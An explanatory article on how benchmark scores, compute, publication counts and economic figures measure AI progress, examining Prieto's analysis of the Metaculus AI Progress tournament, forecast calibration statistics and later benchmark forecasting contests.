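# Benchmarks, compute, publication counts and economic indicators as measures of AI progress, and why they diverge

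## What counts as an indicator of AI progress, and how a forecast of one is judged

An indicator of AI progress is a regularly measured quantity that people use to judge how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. Forecasters mostly use four kinds. Benchmark scores measure performance on a fixed set of tasks under a scoring rule, such as the share of listed software bugs that a model repairs. Compute is processing power, such as the number of arithmetic operations per second that a dollar spent on graphics chips buys. Publication counts are numbers of research papers, such as those on one branch of machine learning that appear on the preprint server arXiv before a given date. Economic figures are amounts of money or market shares, such as the stock-market value of a large technology company. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) sorted the questions of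 one forecasting contest into these four groups and found that the crowd on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had underestimated the benchmark results and overestimated the other three, though it overestimated the economic figures only slightly.

### Measures and what they stand for

By AI progress, people mostly mean that machines become able to do more things, or to do them better. Nothing measures this directly, so it has to be inferred from benchmarks, compute, publication counts and economic indicators. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, splits the inference into two steps, first from the measurement to whatever it measured, and then from that to what people care about. School exams involve the same two steps. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 answers right is probably better at math than one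 who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. Benchmark scores rank models in roughly this way, but they reveal little about the size of the gap between them, because a small rise in score may go with a large rise in ability at one point on the scale and almost none at another.

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users take it to measure. The classic treatment is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which uses hunger as one of its examples. An experimenter can record to the minute how long ago an animal last ate. But if hunger means the body's need for food, elapsed time is a poor measure of it, since an animal that spent the day running needs more food than one that slept. Similarly, a count of papers or chips can be exact and still fail to track AI progress.

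*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, lists several kinds of evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to, among them whether the tasks cover the important parts of an ability, whether scores predict performance in real settings, and whether they correlate with tests of similar abilities and only with those. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a version of the correlation check to 56 benchmarks. One score, BBQ-accuracy, is meant to measure bias, but its ranking of models is closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, so it may be measuring reasoning instead.

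A measure can also turn out better than the notion it started from. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and a column of mercury had no obvious connection to hotness. Mercury readings replaced touch as the measure because different observers read them alike, because they made regularities sharper (samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading), and because physicists eventually worked out why mercury expands with heat. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI capability that would determine the right unit, so the case for each indicator has to rest on looser evidence.

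### From inputs to outcomes

The four kinds of indicator diverge partly because they measure different stages of one process. Investors' money pays for chips and researchers, and the researchers use the chips to make capable models. Companies turn the models into products, and people and firms learn to use them, which may eventually increase revenue and productivity. Compute is an input near the start of this process, while benchmark scores measure capability in the middle. Economic indicators span the whole process. Investment is an input, revenue is an outcome, and a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, so it can rise years before anyone uses the products. Publication counts are harder to place because papers are both a product of research and an input to later research. The count also falls when a laboratory stops publishing its methods, even if its research continues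 at the same pace.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks all four kinds of measure, and its co-chairs wrote that the data "does not point in a single direction". The computing power behind notable models had grown roughly 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Performance on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a single year, and the number of publications kept growing. Adoption of AI by organizations reached 88%, but deployment of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) was still in single digits in nearly all business functions. These two figures are far apart because the first covers AI in general and the second covers only one demanding use. American consumers got an estimated $172 billion a year of value from generative AI tools, but the tools were often free, so much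 of that value would not be counted in companies' revenue.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a widely discussed explanation for why the links are so loose. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* divides the process that leads from capability to social impact into four stages: developing models, building products, users learning, and organizations and law changing. Each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage in order: large language models, an AI code editor, individuals creating simple apps with AI, and extreme personalization.

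Delays can arise at any of these points. "Thinking" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using them nearly a year after their first release. The capability already existed, but use rose dramatically only after a product change, when GPT-5 came with a switch that chose the model automatically. Their example of a worse delay is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernizing are plain. A forecaster who considered only the technology would have predicted widespread use of thinking models too early and would, so far, have been wrong about air traffic control.

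Even without delay, a gain at one link need not produce a gain of similar size at the next. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* contrasts an autopilot with a system that attempts scientific breakthroughs. An autopilot that gets most control inputs right is useless, so improving from 50% to 95% on a flying test might produce no sales, and all the sales might come from the last fraction of a percent. The scientific system could be worth a fortune with a success rate of a few percent. The chain also loops back, since revenue from this year's products pays for next year's chips. Investors who expect success will pay for chips before the revenue exists, so a surge in compute may reflect past results or hopes for future ones.

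Narayanan and Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion from their four stages, that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. This is disputed. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sees AI systems that improve their own successors as a crux of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks that lie outside the technology. The links between the stages are loose whoever is right. Someone who expects the later stages to speed up enormously can still agree that, in any given year, a benchmark and a revenue figure measure different stages.

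### Two meanings of "diverge"

When people say that indicators of AI progress diverge, they may mean that the indicators grow at different rates, or that forecasts overestimate some and underestimate others. Either can be true without the other.

In a hypothetical year, the number of papers on a subject doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, while the best score on a test rises from 60% to 66%. If the median forecast was 3,000 papers and a score of 63%, forecasters overestimated the number of papers and underestimated the score, even though the number of papers grew much faster. "Overestimated" means only that the forecast was higher than the actual value, whether that value grew quickly, grew slowly or fell.

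Comparing growth rates across different kinds of indicator is unreliable. A test score stops at 100%, whereas a sum of money can keep doubling, and there is no standard way to convert a percentage point on a test into dollars of revenue. Forecast misses are easier to compare, because each one measures an outcome against what forecasters thought likely for that same quantity. But a miss also depends partly on the forecasters. If they expected the number of papers to triple only because it had tripled the year before, their error may reflect careless extrapolation more than any shortfall in AI research.

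### Judging a forecast of a number

A full forecast of a number is a spread of probability over all the values the number might take. The forecaster who expected 3,000 papers might have filled in the spread like this:

| Probability that the count comes out lower | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,900 |
| 25% (lower quartile) | 2,400 |
| 50% (median) | 3,000 |
| 75% (upper quartile) | 3,700 |
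| 90% | 4,500 |

The median is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The two quartiles enclose the middle half of the probability, so here the forecaster gives even odds that the count lands between 2,400 and 3,700.

The outcome percentile is the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the actual count, here 2,000. In the table, 10% of the probability lies below 1,900 and 15% between 1,900 and 2,400. Since 2,000 is a fifth of the way through that band, the percentile is 10 plus a fifth of 15, or 13, if the probability is spread evenly within the band. A percentile of 50 means the median was exactly right. Values near 0 mean the forecast was much too high, and values near 100 mean it was much too low. For quantities where lower is better, such as perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text), Prieto flipped the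 scale so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than the crowd expected.

A single outcome at the 13th percentile is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, since even a good forecaster should see outcomes that low now and then. Judging the forecaster takes many questions. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a quarter of the outcomes should fall below the lower quartile, a quarter between the lower quartile and the median, and so on. The same holds for tenths and hundredths, so over many questions the outcome percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100.

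In symbols, let F(x) be the probability that the forecast puts on values up to x, and let X be the value that occurs. If X behaves like a random draw from the forecast, and F is continuous and rising, then for any u between 0 and 1

P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u,

which is the definition of an even spread. Statisticians call F(X) the probability integral transform, and they call a forecaster who passes this test calibrated.

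*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the patterns an uneven spread of percentiles can take. If outcomes bunch around the 50th percentile of the forecasts, the forecast ranges were too wide, and if they pile up at both ends, the ranges were too narrow. A lean to one side shows bias, a tendency to miss in the same direction. Unbiased forecasts can still produce an uneven spread, because a forecaster whose ranges are too narrow can miss high and low equally often.

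Pooling different kinds of questions can also hide bias. Suppose a forecaster answers four questions about paper counts, with outcome percentiles of 6, 13, 31 and 44, and four about test scores, with 57, 69, 81 and 94. Together, the eight results look excellent, with two in each quarter of the scale and an average of about 49. But the forecaster's median was too high for every paper count and too low for every test score. Eight questions is a small sample, though. A calibrated forecaster would see all four paper counts fall below the median one time in sixteen by chance, and more often if a single event pushed several of the counts in the same direction.

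Calibration alone does not show how informative a forecast is. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a weather forecaster who knows only long-run averages with an ideal one who makes full use of today's conditions. Both are calibrated, but the ideal forecaster is sharper, meaning that its forecasts concentrate probability more tightly. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

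The log score reflects both qualities in a single number. For a continuous quantity, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast placed on the value that occurred. If the question's range is treated as one unit long, a forecast spread evenly across it scores zero. If that range ran from 0 to 6,000 papers, the forecaster in the table, who put 1.8 times the even density on the actual count of 2,000, would score ln 1.8, or about 0.59. This is better than the even forecast's score, even though the forecaster overestimated the count. The score measures how much probability was placed near the actual value, not whether the forecast was too high or too low, so bias has to be checked using the percentiles.

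## The Metaculus tournament of 2020 to 2023 and its split result

The finding that forecasters underestimated benchmarks and overestimated everything else comes from one contest, the Forecasting AI Progress tournament on Metaculus. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that published Prieto's analysis, commissioned the questions in 2019, and forecasting opened in December 2020. Forecasters predicted quantities at dates from six months to more than six years away. The questions also ran on a second platform, Hypermind, but Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts.

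### Rules and incentives

The prize pool was $50,000, according to the tournament's home page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*. Of this, $6,500 was for essays on the future of AI and the rest was for forecasts. Three rounds of about 30 questions each covered the short, medium and long term. The five best forecasters in a round shared a prize of $7,000 to $9,000, and the five best overall shared $20,000. Forecasters had to answer every question in a round to win a prize, so someone who followed image recognition closely might also have to predict the software industry's share of American GDP.

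Prieto presumed that the prize money had made people more careful than they were on ordinary Metaculus questions, but it gave them no direct reason to be careful on a third of the questions in his data. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion* told participants that questions running past about mid-February 2022 would not count toward their performance. By June 2023, when Prieto last updated his analysis, 69 questions had resolved unambiguously, and 23 of those concerned later dates. The rounds had also closed by mid-April 2021, so the crowd's final forecasts for February 2023 were nearly two years old when the outcome was known.

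Prieto counts 111 questions, whereas Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* lists 90, and Metaculus' *Contests* lists 29, 29 and 30 for the three rounds. Neither Prieto nor Metaculus explains the difference. Some questions asked for values at several dates, and Prieto may have counted each date separately, but this is a guess.

Questions about near dates resolve first, so the 69 resolved questions are not a random sample of the 111. The tournament's evidence so far covers forecasts up to about two years ahead and includes none of the six-year questions.

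For each question, Prieto took the Metaculus Prediction when the question closed. Metaculus describes this as an aggregate that gives more weight to people with good records and then "extremises", meaning it pushes the combined forecast toward greater confidence to correct for known habits of crowds. The site's simpler aggregate, the Community Prediction, is a median weighted toward recent forecasts.

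### The pooled result and the split

Prieto first asked whether the 69 outcome percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, as they would be for a calibrated forecaster. He used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the widest gap between the observed spread and an even one. Writing S(u) for the share of outcomes at or below percentile u, with both expressed as fractions, the test statistic is

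D = max |S(u) − u|.

With 69 independent questions, D would exceed about 0.16 only 5% of the time if the true spread were even. The percentiles Prieto released with his analysis give a D of about 0.13. The widest gap is near the bottom, where 12 of the 69 outcomes (17%) fell at or below the 4th percentile. Because D is below 0.16, he could not reject an even spread, and he reported no evidence of bias in the pooled data.

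The picture changed when he separated the four categories. The averages and intervals below follow from the same percentiles, rounded to whole points.

| Category | Resolved questions | Average outcome percentile | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 52 to 74 |
| Economic figures | 10 | 37 | 21 to 54 |
| Compute | 10 | 24 | 8 to 40 |
| Publication counts | 17 | 23 | 13 to 32 |

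Each interval is the average plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the percentiles, n is the number of questions, and t is a multiplier a little above 2 that grows as n shrinks. The benchmark interval does not overlap the compute or publication intervals, and it overlaps the economic interval by only about two points. The economic interval contains 50, so Prieto called those forecasts slight overestimates but consistent with no bias.

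His other test was a regression with benchmarks as the baseline:

percentile = a + b₁(economic) + b₂(compute) + b₃(publications) + error.

The terms in brackets equal 1 for a question in that category and 0 otherwise, so a is the benchmark average and each b is a category's distance from it. The distances are about −26, −39 and −40 points, and Prieto reported p-values below 0.01 for all three. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if no real difference existed. Prieto still hedged on the economic result, which is significant even though its interval overlaps with the benchmark one. Two intervals can overlap slightly while the difference between their averages is significant.

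Both tests compare categories with each other. Testing whether the crowd underestimated benchmarks at all requires a comparison with 50, which the benchmark interval only just excludes. The evidence that benchmarks differed from the other categories is much stronger than the evidence that the crowd was too low on benchmarks.

Three benchmark outcomes at percentile 0 lower the benchmark average considerably. Without them, it rises to 69, with an interval of 60 to 79. Two concerned *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, and one concerned WikiSQL, a test of turning English questions into database queries. They are at percentile 0 because the record had not moved and each question's range began at the existing record. This exaggerates the error, at least for the Atari game, where the crowd had put a tall peak of probability at the bottom of the range and earned two of the four best log scores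 in the tournament. But it would be odd to exclude the three questions altogether, because the crowd's median forecast was for some progress in each case and there was none.

### Large percentiles, small misses

An outcome percentile measures a miss relative to the width of the forecast. COCO tests how well models locate objects in photographs. The crowd's median forecast for the best COCO score in June 2021 was 57.4, with the middle half of its probability between 57.3 and 57.6. The actual record was 58.7, which put the outcome at the 97th percentile even though the median was off by only about 2%. Apart from the Atari game, every benchmark median came within about 8% of the result. The medians for publication counts missed by up to 23%, and one chip-price forecast was almost three times the actual value.

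The crowd underestimated progress mostly because it was too sure the current record would stand, and much less because research went beyond what people had imagined. Prieto suspected that in several of the biggest benchmark misses, forecasters had settled on the existing record as weeks passed without news. A new paper then raised the record by an amount that was unsurprising given the longer trend. A record also cannot fall, so a narrow forecast centred on the current one can only miss by being too low.

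Whether the crowd underestimated or overestimated progress on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, depended on the date in the question. The record was 90.94 on all three dates the tournament asked about. That score fell at the 88th percentile of the forecast for June 2021, the 35th for January 2022, and the 11th for February 2023, because the crowd expected little improvement in the short run and steady improvement after that.

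The benchmark category as a whole followed this pattern. The next table gives the average outcome percentile for each period the questions covered, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Category | First half of 2021 | Second half of 2021 to January 2022 | Second half of 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 77 (11) | 65 (10) | 47 (11) |
| Economic figures | 52 (4) | 47 (3) | 8 (3) |
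| Compute | 25 (3) | 6 (3) | 37 (4) |
| Publication counts | 34 (6) | 20 (6) | 13 (5) |

Forecasters underestimated benchmark results a few months to a year ahead, but not in the longest forecasts, shown in the last column. Part of the decline may come from the wording, since five of the eleven latest benchmark questions counted only models trained without extra data, and two of the three zeros are in that column. Even so, the tournament does not show that forecasters are too cautious about AI capabilities over several years. The gap between benchmarks and the other categories remains in the last column, but all four averages there are below 50.

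The economic row is simpler to explain. Its forecasts were close to unbiased until the last period, when three outcomes fell at the 19th, 4th and 1st percentiles. The two lowest were stock-market prices measured after the 2022 slump.

Prieto also wrote that over-optimistic forecasts were very over-optimistic, with the outcome more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The percentiles he released do not support this as worded. Of the 38 outcomes below the 50th percentile, 14 fell below the 10th and 24 between the 10th and the 50th. Still, 37% of the outcomes below the median fell in the lowest tenth, compared with the 20% expected of a calibrated forecaster. Six of the 14 were publication counts. Prieto did not think the big surprises were near misses, such as a record falling the day before a question resolved.

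### One surprise, several questions

All the intervals and p-values so far treat the 69 questions as independent. Many share a subject and nearly all cover the same period, so they provide less evidence than 69 independent questions would.

Suppose an unbiased crowd forecasts four benchmarks at three dates each, and all twelve outcomes land above its median forecast. If the questions were independent, the chance of this would be (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 4,000. If one breakthrough, or the lack of one, decided all three outcomes for each benchmark, there would be only four independent outcomes, and the chance would be 1 in 16. The same result would then be much weaker evidence of bias.

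Most real cases lie between these two. If n percentiles each have standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard error of their average is

(σ/√n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For a calibrated forecaster, σ is 100/√12, or about 29. If ten questions have an average percentile of 30 and ρ is 0, the standard error is 9.1, the average lies 2.2 standard errors below 50, and the p-value is about 0.03. If ρ is 0.3, the same average has a standard error of 17.6 and a p-value of about 0.25. At that correlation, ten questions carry as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

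The tournament had many such links. Most publication questions used three overlapping windows, starting in December 2020, January 2021 and February 2021, so a relevant paper posted that spring counted in all three. One surge in graphics-card prices caused the two worst misses on compute questions. The economic questions included Alphabet's market value and the price of a fund of technology shares, which tend to fall together.

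A rough correction is to average the percentiles within each subject first and treat the subject as the unit. This reduces the 32 benchmark questions to 13 subjects, with an average of 62 and an interval of about 45 to 79, which includes 50. Dropping the three zeros, which come from questions where nothing happened, moves the interval to about 57 to 80, so the conclusion about benchmarks depends on how one treats those questions. Compute has five subjects and the economic figures have six, and their intervals also include 50. Only the publication counts, with six subjects averaging 24 and an interval of about 5 to 43, are clearly below 50.

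After grouping by subject, the difference between benchmarks and publications is still roughly three and a half standard errors, and it is the most robust part of Prieto's result. However, grouping by subject does not account for shared timing. If arXiv's overall growth slowed in 2021, all six publication subjects would have dropped together, and treating them as six independent observations would again overstate the evidence.

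### Prieto's doubts, and the exchange with Metaculus

Prieto warned that nobody else had thoroughly vetted the analysis. He noted that the split is consistent with AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while attention and real-world impact lag, but he gave reasons to doubt this interpretation.

One was the relevance of the TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. He doubted that it reveals much about AI, since most of those machines run numerical simulations and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. That doubt applies to six of the ten resolved compute questions. Two of those six were about America's share of the TOP500's computing power, where a high number has no obvious connection to faster AI progress. Another two of the ten were the graphics-card questions, which leaves two, both on the largest amount of compute used to train a model. For one of them the recorded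 percentile, 12, looks like a mistake, because the outcome lay between the forecast's lower quartile and its median.

He raised a similar doubt about publications, since the number of new preprints over about six months might depend more on conference schedules than on underlying growth. His last doubt was about timing. Most of the forecasts came due before, or very soon after, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by mid-2023 the field felt qualitatively different to him. The latest resolved questions concerned mid-February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out.

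In the comments under the post, Peter Mühlbacher, who disclosed that he worked for Metaculus, asked how much of the result was a statistical artefact and how much a lasting bias. He made this testable by asking how likely the crowd was to be too low again if a comparable number of new benchmark questions resolved. Prieto replied the next day, on 2 August 2023, that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He declined to extrapolate to future questions because forecasters might have learned to expect more, as he certainly had, or AI progress might slow down, though he would not bet on a slowdown.

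Prieto was less confident about the other three categories. He wrote that they had fewer questions, and that some had special circumstances that made the evidence of bias much weaker. The biggest compute misses were on graphics-card prices, which had probably risen because of temporary supply problems after the pandemic and temporary demand from cryptocurrency miners. But the publication counts lean more consistently to one side than the benchmarks do, and graphics-card prices don't explain that, so his caution makes more sense for compute than for papers.

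A week later, prompted by Prieto's post, Mühlbacher opened a Metaculus question on the average outcome percentile of future benchmark questions, where 0.5 would mean that forecasts leaned neither high nor low. Mühlbacher warned forecasters that the crowd might now overreact to the post and aim too high. Later evidence from other forecasters suggests that the tendency to forecast benchmark results too low was not permanent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts on benchmarks of AI research skills were mostly on target.

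### How accurate the crowd was

Bias aside, the forecasts were not very informative. Their log scores at closing averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for the site's resolved questions about continuous quantities. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, which is the score for spreading probability evenly across the possible answers. Prieto concluded that the crowd "narrowly beats chance", and suggested that the questions were harder than usual or that forecasters had put in less or poorer effort.

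Mühlbacher objected to both comparisons. A perfect forecast of the sum of two dice gives the totals 5 to 9 more probability than an even spread would, and the other totals less. Those five totals come up on two thirds of rolls, so even a perfect forecast beats the even spread only 67% of the time. A figure of 70% therefore doesn't by itself show poor skill. He also thought it unfair to compare these scores with the site's average, because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the outcome, which is unusual on Metaculus. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat but defended the even spread as the best baseline he had for these quantities.

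Two questions about graphics cards also lower the average considerably. Their forecasts scored −8.07 and −5.67, while the other 67 average about 0.93. The log score has no lower limit, so a single forecast that puts almost no probability on what happens can cancel the gains from a dozen good ones.

Prieto found no relation between the log score and the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100 per question. He suspected that extra forecasters add little beyond 25 or so. He also found no relation between the score and the time from a question's closing to its outcome, but his estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The 95% interval was −0.002 to 0.002 points per day. Over the 550 days that separate the shortest forecasts from the long ones, that allows a change of 1.1 points in either direction, which is more than the average score.

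### Earlier reviews of the Metaculus record

Others had reviewed Metaculus's AI forecasts before Prieto, and their conclusions differed. In July 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon examined 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected too much progress. Most of the evidence came from 41 questions on whether some development would happen by a given date. The crowd's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low would be about 2.5%. Dillon pointed out that they probably were not independent, since a general speed-up or slowdown in AI would affect many of them at once, so the true chance was higher.

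Dillon found no overall bias on 16 numeric questions, with eight outcomes showing faster progress than the crowd had predicted and eight showing slower. But the forecast ranges were far too narrow, as only two of the 16 outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast, where a calibrated crowd would have placed about eight. Several of the tournament's benchmark forecasts were also too narrow. Dillon used forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, whereas Prieto used the final ones, so the two reviews did not measure quite the same thing.

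In 2023 Metaculus published an analysis in reply to a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. It covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about continuous quantities. It scored the yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. In a simulation that also assumed independent questions, even a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same probabilities did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

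For the continuous questions, Metaculus rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1 and used the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x, and the second term is 1 if the outcome was at or below x and 0 otherwise. The formula averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. On these questions, a forecast that spread probability evenly would have scored 0.172, while the Community Prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103. When the questions were resampled, the crowd almost never scored as poorly as the even spread.

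"Narrowly beats chance" and "robustly outperforms" can describe much the same forecasts, because the CRPS cannot exceed 1 on any question, while a log score can be arbitrarily bad. Metaculus acknowledged in the discussion that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst continuous AI questions and that extremising made this worse. Prieto used the extremised forecast in his analysis, so some of his outcomes might have landed at less extreme percentiles of the plainer Community Prediction.

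The Metaculus analysis tested forecasting skill, not the direction of errors, so it isn't evidence for or against the split. It also isn't fully independent evidence, because its AI questions included the tournament's own series. Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts, so one reader asked for the data and code. The company pointed to its public data interface and offered to share the code.

Prieto also compared the tournament with a smaller series that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020, in which top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts made the predictions. Of its 34 resolved questions, 23 were yes-or-no and 11 continuous. The average log score on the continuous questions was 1.766, far better than the tournament's 0.701. Prieto found no bias on either type, apart from a very weak sign of underconfidence on the yes-or-no questions, meaning that the probabilities should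 have been somewhat closer to 0 or 100%. The better scores might reflect better forecasters or easier questions. The pooled tournament data also showed no bias, and eleven continuous questions are too few to divide by category, so the earlier series could have had the same split undetected.

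## Benchmark scores: what they measure and how forecasts of them have fared

In forecasting contests, a benchmark question usually concerns the state-of-the-art score, which is the best result that any AI system has reached on a test by a given date. If sᵢ is the score of system i, the state of the art at time t is

S(t) = max sᵢ, over all systems with a published score by t.

The highest score on a benchmark tends to rise as people test more systems, even if the new ones are no better than the old. Suppose ten models each have an 80% chance of solving any given problem, independently, on a test of 500 problems. The standard deviation of one model's score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 82.8%.

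The record also leaves out good systems that nobody tested. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if someone had tested them.

### The S-curve

The problems on a test differ in difficulty. Weak models fail nearly all of them, including those they are getting closer to solving, so the score hardly moves. Then many problems of middling difficulty come within reach at about the same time and the score shoots up. At the end only the hardest remain, and the score levels off because it cannot pass 100%. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve,

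s(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date at which the score reaches 50% and k sets the pace. The score rises by k × s × (100 − s)/100 points a year, which is about five times as fast at 50% as at 5% or 95%. The odds of solving a problem, s/(100 − s), grow by the same factor every year, so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line.

In the following made-up example, the odds quadruple every year. The forecaster extends a straight line through the last two scores to predict the next one.

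| Year | Actual score | Straight-line forecast | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | | |
| 1 | 14% | | |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | −15 |
| 3 | 73% | 66% | −7 |
| 4 | 91% | 105% | +14 |
| 5 | 98% | 110% | +12 |

The forecasts are too low while the curve steepens and too high once it flattens, although the underlying pace never changes. Nobody would predict 105%, but even a forecast of 100% would be too high.

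Even someone who knows the shape of the curve can forecast too high a score if the highest achievable score is below 100%. Suppose a tenth of the problems have incorrect answer keys, so that no model can score above 90%. The scores in years 2 and 3 are then 36% and 65%. Fitting a curve that ends at 100% gives a forecast of 86% for year 4, while the actual score is 82%.

Most new benchmarks start near the flat bottom of the curve, because researchers build them to be hard for existing models. For example, when MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students, came out in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of them. According to Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper on the blog Planned Obsolescence, MATH's creators noted that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and thought substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecaster who extended that trend would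 have expected very little progress.

### The misses of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. For June 2022, their central forecast on MATH was 12.7%, and they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The record was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test drawn from exams in many subjects, they expected a rise from 44% to 57%. The result was 68%, which they had also considered very unlikely.

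The forecasts for the other two benchmarks missed by less. Forecasters expected 73% on Something Something v2, which tests whether models recognise actions in short videos, and progress was somewhat faster. They expected 70% on a version of the image test CIFAR-10 in which an adversary alters the pictures to fool the model, and progress was somewhat slower. It was the only one of the four benchmarks that measured robustness to deliberate attack, and the only one on which the forecasters were too optimistic.

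The size of the MATH miss is partly luck. The 50.3% score came from a paper on a model called Minerva, published the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be, which made some forecasters look more confident than they were.

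However, neither excuse fully explains the forecast errors. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a separate MATH forecast with no limit on its width. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. The experts may have been further off than the contestants, since Steinhardt had considered Hypermind's MATH forecasts aggressive, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues.

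In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and these were much better. The results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better still. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, was again far outside their range. Their median MMLU forecast had at one point been 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated would come from simply combining two published methods. Within weeks of the earlier surprise, some forecasters had adjusted, but others had not, despite having the same public information and money at stake.

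The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran over the same months, June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in a subject such as AI or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups assigned to the AI results that occurred.

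| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the figures for the three tests are the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, the results lie between about the 57th and 79th percentiles of the experts' forecasts and between the 80th and 93rd percentiles of the superforecasters'. The experts' forecasts were too low in each case, but not shockingly so. The olympiad result surprised both groups more.

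The superforecasters seem to have lacked current knowledge of AI. In the tournament's opening stage, around the time that Minerva reached 50% on MATH, they put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors, since the same participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than 2024 brought. Across the resolved questions, the superforecasters' accuracy was nearly identical to the experts'.

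The tournament's organisers also compared people with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule over the 38 questions, and the group's median did no better than the trend. Many of the questions favoured such rules, because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI tests, however, a forecast of no change would have been even further below the results than people's forecasts were.

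### Close forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, a more engaged group of forecasters was predicting benchmark scores much more accurately. AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, invited people to forecast five benchmarks for the end of 2025, along with some questions on risk, revenue and public opinion. According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 respondents came through X and AI Digest's newsletter, 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They therefore expected much faster AI progress than most people do, and were probably better informed about AI than the generalists of 2022.

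| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
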